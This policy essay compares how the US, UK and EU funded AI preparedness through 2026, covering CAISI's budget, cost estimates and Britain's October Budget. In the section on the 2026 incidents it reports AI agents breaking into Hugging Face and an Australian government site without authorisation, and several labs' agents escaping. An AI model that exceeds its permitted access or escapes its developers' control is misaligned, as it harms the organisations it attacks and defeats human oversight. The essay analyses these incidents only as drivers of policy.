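Six programmes are too few to establish a cause. If someone filled in the table's five columns by tossing a coin for each entry, there would be about an 8% chance that at least one column matched the survivors perfectly. A false match is even more likely when the entries depend on the judgement of a writer who already knows which programmes lasted. For example, Loran-C had some users in 2010, and counting them as a "yes" would break the pattern.

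It is also unclear whether organised groups keep programmes going or form because the programmes last. Programmes that last tend to acquire employees, suppliers and admirers, who then look like the reason they lasted. The Dutch water boards existed centuries before the national flood standards, and astronomers were campaigning before NASA had much of a budget for its asteroid search, so in those cases the group probably came first. In Finland, however, the government organised many of the companies itself.

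All six programmes also belong to rich countries, and two of the three that lasted followed national disasters, the 1953 flood in the Netherlands and the war in Finland. Wealth can't be the whole explanation, because the United States had programmes that lapsed as well as one that lasted. Nor is a past disaster always necessary, since the American asteroid programme lasted although no American city has ever lost people to an asteroid. But a country without painful memories might not build Finland's system in the first place, even though it could copy the levy.

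A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. Two years later, the government and the Red Cross started a network of volunteers to warn villages and lead people to shelters. The network has lasted for more than half a century, though the country was very poor for most of that time. Many of the shelters are also used as schools, so teachers and parents have a reason to maintain them. A severe cyclone in 2007 killed fewer than 5,000 people. However, cyclones strike Bangladesh often, so this case is better evidence about the effect of everyday use than about preparing for remote threats.

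New Orleans fits the explanation less well. Its levees had federal money, a 1965 law requiring hurricane protection, and local boards that collected taxes and inspected them. Residents depended on the pumps after every heavy rain. The programme had survived for 40 years but was still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina hit in August 2005. Several floodwalls collapsed before the water reached the top, because engineers had misjudged the soil beneath them.

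## What has moved AI preparedness budgets since 2023

The oldest public programmes to prepare for dangerous AI date from 2023, so it is too early to tell which will last. But governments have made several rounds of budget decisions about them, some before and some after AI agents began breaking into other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026. These decisions give a rough idea of whether funding responds to expert warnings, to incidents, or to the bargaining that shapes any budget.

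Governments often announce money before they spend it, and the two are easy to confuse. An American president can request money, and a committee can approve a bill that authorises it, but an agency cannot spend it until Congress appropriates it. British ministers often announce a total that departments will spend over several years.

### Ten million dollars a year

The main American programme is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and helps write standards for them. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

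Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Funding stayed flat over those three years even though the presidency changed hands, the office dropped the word "safety" from its name, and AI models improved enormously. CAISI may have received less than $10 million for 2026, because MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* describes that year's money as "up to $10 million" out of $55 million for NIST's AI research.

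The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts CAISI's budget at about $15 million a year. That includes a $10 million loan, which CAISI could use over 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a government fund for updating federal computer systems. A second loan may be harder to get. The fund has favoured full repayment since May 2025, and House and Senate appropriators have proposed only $5 million for the whole fund in 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026).

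People have suggested several larger sums for CAISI, but Congress hasn't provided any of them.

| Amount | Origin | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million for 2026 | Appropriation | Granted, as an upper limit |
| $10 million over 2025 and 2026 | Loan | Granted |
| $20 million a year | House bill to put CAISI into law | A committee approved it in June |
| $27 million for 2027 | President's budget request | Awaiting Congress |
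| $84 million a year | IFP's estimate of what CAISI needs | A recommendation |
| $100 million a year | Amendment to the House bill | Its sponsor withdrew it |

Congress hasn't settled the 2027 budget, so agencies are running on a stopgap law that expires on December 11. A new stopgap would by default keep most funding at existing levels and exclude new programmes, as Rosenberg (2026) explains in *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding*. In late November the White House sent Congress a 12-page list of exceptions it wanted, including $5 billion for missile defence, $2 billion for returning to the Moon, and about $70 million for monitoring biological threats and infectious diseases. The published accounts of the list mention no funding for CAISI.

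CAISI may therefore have less money after the incidents of 2026 than before. If the loan has run out and the stopgap continues, its budget falls from about $15 million a year to $10 million. NIST could make up the difference, since IFP estimates that about 70% of NIST's $1.1 billion research account is flexible. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of the bill that would fund NIST next year, doesn't mention CAISI either.

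### Where the $84 million comes from

IFP's researchers sorted the tasks that the administration had already given CAISI into four kinds of work. They estimated how many people each would need after talking to organisations that test AI models and comparing staff numbers with CAISI's British equivalent. They put the cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, based on a top civil-service salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover other costs.

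| Work | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI and running the tests | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |

These come to $52 million. IFP then adds managers and support staff, 10% for overheads, and a further 18% for outside contracts and computing:

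total = staff costs × 1.10 × 1.18

Working backwards from $84 million gives staff costs of about $65 million, or roughly 185 people, and about $6 million for computing. The computing figure looks low for an office that would have to run the most advanced models repeatedly, though developers might provide some computing for free.

The estimate is a reasonable price for the listed tasks, but it doesn't show how much harm they would prevent, so a finance official can't use it alone to justify the money. If the extra $69 million a year averted 1% of a $1 trillion loss, the emergency would need a yearly chance of about 1 in 145 for the increase to pay for itself. Many of the people who work at CAISI would find that chance plausible, but it is high for anyone who thinks such an emergency remote.

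More money might also achieve little unless officials have to consider the findings it funds. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes an office with strong technical staff and little influence. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head four days into the job, and in June the administration stopped the office from publishing its assessments of models. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's new models shortly before the Commerce Department restricted them that month, but its findings apparently had little effect on the decision.

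### The Action Plan's advice on incidents

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends that NIST work with industry to include AI in the standards, procedures and portable equipment that incident-response teams use. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, would revise its response playbooks to cover AI systems. The plan also proposes a centre through which companies running critical infrastructure could warn one another about AI-related attacks and weaknesses.

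These recommendations don't legally bind the agencies, as IFP points out, and no identifiable money has followed them. IFP also costed a smaller version of CAISI at $26 million a year. It could run basic tests of models, but it would have only a minimal part in setting up the warning centre and couldn't work AI incident response into industry standards. The president requested $27 million for CAISI, including a $16 million increase for rapid testing of new models, evaluating Chinese models, and tracking AI progress in the United States and abroad.

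Even if Congress granted the whole request, CAISI probably still couldn't do the incident-response work that the same administration had recommended. CISA could rewrite a playbook without a special appropriation, but training and equipping the people who would follow it costs more.

### Cuts at the agencies that would respond

CISA and an office in the Energy Department would handle much of the response to an AI emergency that disabled computers or power supplies. The administration has tried to shrink both.

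In May 2025 the White House proposed cutting the 2026 budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) by $491 million, or about 17%. The proposed cut is more than 30 times the yearly resources of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CISA also lost around a third of its staff during 2025 through departures and lay-offs, which shows how much capacity an agency can lose without a vote in Congress. In February 2026 Congress passed a large package of budgets for the year but gave CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security, only another two weeks of stopgap funding, according to Mondaq's *Congress Enacts AI Provisions In Five-Bill Spending Package* (2026). Senators later proposed $2.68 billion for CISA in 2027, about 7% less than Congress provided in 2024, before adjusting for inflation.

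The Energy Department's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response helps power companies prepare for attacks and breakdowns. According to MeriTalk, the office had $200 million in 2025 and $190 million in 2026, and the administration has requested just over $160 million for 2027. (MeriTalk's article leaves three zeros off these figures, but *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* (Eos, 2026) confirms the $190 million.) The proposed cut of about $30 million is larger than the administration's entire request for CAISI.

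The administration would also move some of the office's research money from traditional cybersecurity to AI, including research on using AI to protect energy systems. It would give nothing to the programme for policy, preparedness and risk analysis. The office as a whole would shrink, although an official who searched the budget for "AI" could think preparedness was growing.

The proposed cuts to CISA and the energy office fit a wider effort to shrink civilian agencies, and there is little sign that anyone proposed them after judging AI emergencies improbable. The same administration wanted to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by 57% and NASA's by 24% in 2026, and Congress ignored most of those requests, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. Congress may also refuse the cuts to CISA and the energy office.

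### What the incidents of 2026 changed in Washington

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company where developers share AI models and data. ITPro reports that the agents reached the company's production database. In September it emerged that an OpenAI agent had also hacked an Australian government website during training. The site was a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*.

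TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026) dates the Australian breach to June, so officials learned of it about three months after it happened. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed escapes by theirs. None of these incidents was a national emergency, but they meant that the argument about AI agents was no longer hypothetical.

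The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told a House committee that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who wrote the bill to put CAISI into law, cited the attack and said CAISI would eventually need about $100 million a year.

But Obernolte had already proposed $100 million in June, when the committee debated his bill. He withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know what CAISI would need, although the committee's senior Democrat said she would have supported it. The committee approved the bill on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The president had requested $27 million even earlier. The attack gave CAISI's supporters a better argument for sums they already wanted, but it hadn't led to an appropriation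 by early December.

On September 29 the White House announced an executive order and a voluntary accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised the policy of working with companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend how to strengthen the federal response to incidents "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. That wording suggests reorganising what the government already has, though the panel could still conclude that agencies need more money.

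The timing leaves some room for change. The report is due around the start of February 2027, and the White House is preparing for a stopgap that lasts until March 31, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers by then and could rewrite the spending bills.

### Britain's October Budget

Britain has spent more on AI preparedness from the start. In 2023 the government gave £100 million to a new taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. No AI system had caused a serious emergency, so ministers had only warnings and the speed of AI progress to go on. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, tests models and studies how to make them safer. The 2025 Spending Review gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. If that covers three or four years, it is £60 million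 to £80 million a year.

According to Transformer, the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Relative to the size of each country's economy, its funding is nearly fifty times CAISI's.

The Budget of October 28, 2026 added at least £415 million for AI security, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by techUK, the technology industry's trade association. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which techUK's breakdown leaves out.

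| Item | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Evaluating models |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Detecting biological threats and developing countermeasures |
| Other biosecurity work | £65 million | Disease surveillance and medical countermeasures |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Finding weaknesses in computer systems |
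| National Cyber Shield, first phase | £60 million | Automated defence against cyberattacks |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Investigating and responding to incidents with rogue agents |

The package totals £455 million. Only the last item, 9% of the money, is plainly for responding to an AI emergency. Adding the £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures raises the share to 23%, but part of that £65 million will go to spotting outbreaks before any response begins. The package has no evident money for keeping hospitals or power grids running without AI. The funding was announced in late October, so departments can have spent little of it by December.

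The AI Security Institute's share will buy better knowledge of what models can do, provided the institute has access to them. In September 2026, TechRadar reports, Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with the British testers until American laboratories had tested them. A larger budget wouldn't have ended the resulting delay. The institute had resumed testing by October 12, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

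### Whether the incidents explain the British money

The sequence of events suggests that the hacking incidents influenced the Budget. In February 2026, an MP asked how the government coordinated its preparations for losing control of AI. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied in March that many experts took the possibility seriously and pointed to research at the AI Security Institute, as Parallel Parliament records. On October 12, after the hacking incidents, he announced that officials would "develop robust ways" to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents. Two weeks later, the Budget included a unit to do so. The unit's purpose is so specific that it is hard to explain without the incidents.

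The incidents had less influence on the rest of the package. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, had announced the Cyber Shield in April, three months before OpenAI's disclosure. Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats* reports that he spoke shortly after Anthropic delayed the public release of its Mythos model, which had found serious software flaws that experts had missed for more than two decades. He was reacting to what a model could do, before any agent had done comparable damage on its own. On the same day, the government promised £90 million over three years for cyber resilience generally, including among small and medium-sized businesses (UK Government, 2026).

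Ordinary politics also played a part. The prime minister and the chancellor had both changed since the 2025 review, and new ministers usually want their own programmes. In its Budget submission, techUK had asked for more money for the institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists the security measures beside money for chip design and home-grown AI companies. The Treasury justifies the measures partly as a way to give investors confidence, which a finance minister could support even while doubting that AI will ever cause a catastrophe.

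The website shutdowns of October 22 almost certainly did not prompt the security funding that Britain's chancellor, John Healey, announced two days later, because the Treasury can hardly have designed six programmes in that time. Governments and companies around the world had taken websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a common programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In Britain, 32 government services went down temporarily, as LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* reports.

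### Money from Brussels and from AI companies

In August 2025 the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received €36 million to run a reserve of private incident-response teams for three years. Member states can call on the teams after a large cyberattack, whether or not AI was involved. The EU planned the reserve before the agents' attacks, mostly with hostile governments and criminals in mind. In the same year the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of contracts to help it assess the risks of advanced models, including loss of control. On these two budget lines, the EU allotted about four times as much to response as to evaluation, the reverse of the British pattern, though neither sum is large for a union of 450 million people.

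Private pledges can be much larger than any of these sums. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, committed $25 billion to curing diseases and "AI resilience". It didn't say how much each would receive or set a deadline. If a tenth of the money went to resilience over ten years, that would be $250 million a year, about 17 times CAISI's resources. But much of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so the money for protection against AI depends partly on the company's value and might be scarcest after an accident that frightened investors.

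Another difficulty with private support is that it may not be cash, as in the British biosecurity initiative. LBC describes the new laboratory as backed by up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic and £100 million from the government. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that the companies are offering credits for using their models. These are useful to a laboratory that needs AI, but they probably cost the companies less than their face value and can't pay for nurses or vaccine storage.

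### Before and after July 21

| | Before OpenAI's disclosure | From the disclosure to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American money | CAISI at $10 million a year, with $27 million requested | No increase for CAISI |
| American law | None; a committee approved the CAISI bill | None; members introduced shutdown bills |
| American voluntary and executive action | AI Action Plan | Industry accord, executive order and task force |
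| British money | £240 million for the AI Security Institute, £90 million for cyber resilience | £455 million in the Budget |
| British law | A cybersecurity bill with no clause on AI incidents | Ministers proposed such a clause |

British and American officials had seen the same incidents, and the attack on Hugging Face involved an American company at each end. The difference in funding probably comes more from how the two countries make budgets than from how likely officials think an emergency is. A British chancellor can announce new programmes and count on a majority in the Commons to pass them, while an American president needs Congress, which was still arguing about the previous spring's requests when the new financial year began. Trump also resists tighter regulation because he fears a slowdown would help China, according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's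 New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), but his budget asks for more money for CAISI.

Four months is also a short time. American spending came within a year of the 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters, but much of the later money for public health shrank as the fear faded. The British sums could follow the same path, since a Budget announcement doesn't oblige the Treasury to keep funding them. Even at its present size, the whole British package is about 0.015% of one year's GDP, while Charles Jones thinks most reasonable assumptions would justify spending 1% a year.

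### Preparedness under other names

This accounting arguably misses most of the money, because engineers who restore a town's water after an ordinary cyberattack could do the same after an attack by an AI agent. Counting all of CISA's proposed $2.68 billion as AI preparedness would put US spending at nearly 180 times CAISI's resources.

Narayan said that a central service for monitoring weaknesses in British government systems had cut the time to fix them from 50 days to eight. Faster fixes help against any hacker. American appropriators have told the Treasury Department to brief them on the danger that AI models could exploit unknown flaws in banks' software, and officials can do that work within the existing cybersecurity budget.

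But the American record looks worse in one respect when the general budgets are counted. CAISI's supporters hope for an extra $12 million in 2027, while the administration proposes to cut $30 million from the energy office alone. An official who believes general capacity is the real preparation for AI emergencies should object more to that cut than to CAISI's small budget.

General capacity also doesn't turn into AI preparedness by itself. According to IFP, CISA still couldn't use Mythos weeks after Anthropic first gave outsiders access to the model, although CISA's staff would have to deal with attacks by models of that kind. The British government warned in October that serious incidents involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread wider than existing response mechanisms can handle, Qazinform reports.

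The objection is therefore fairly strong for cyberattacks and engineered diseases, where existing agencies would do most of the same work, but weak for loss of control. A cybersecurity team can disconnect an infected computer, but when a model escapes, somebody also has to find every copy, persuade its developer and several cloud companies to act, and decide which services to cut off. In the budgets published by December 2026, Britain's £40 million unit comes closest to paying for that work, but it would also have to cover every other kind of AI incident.
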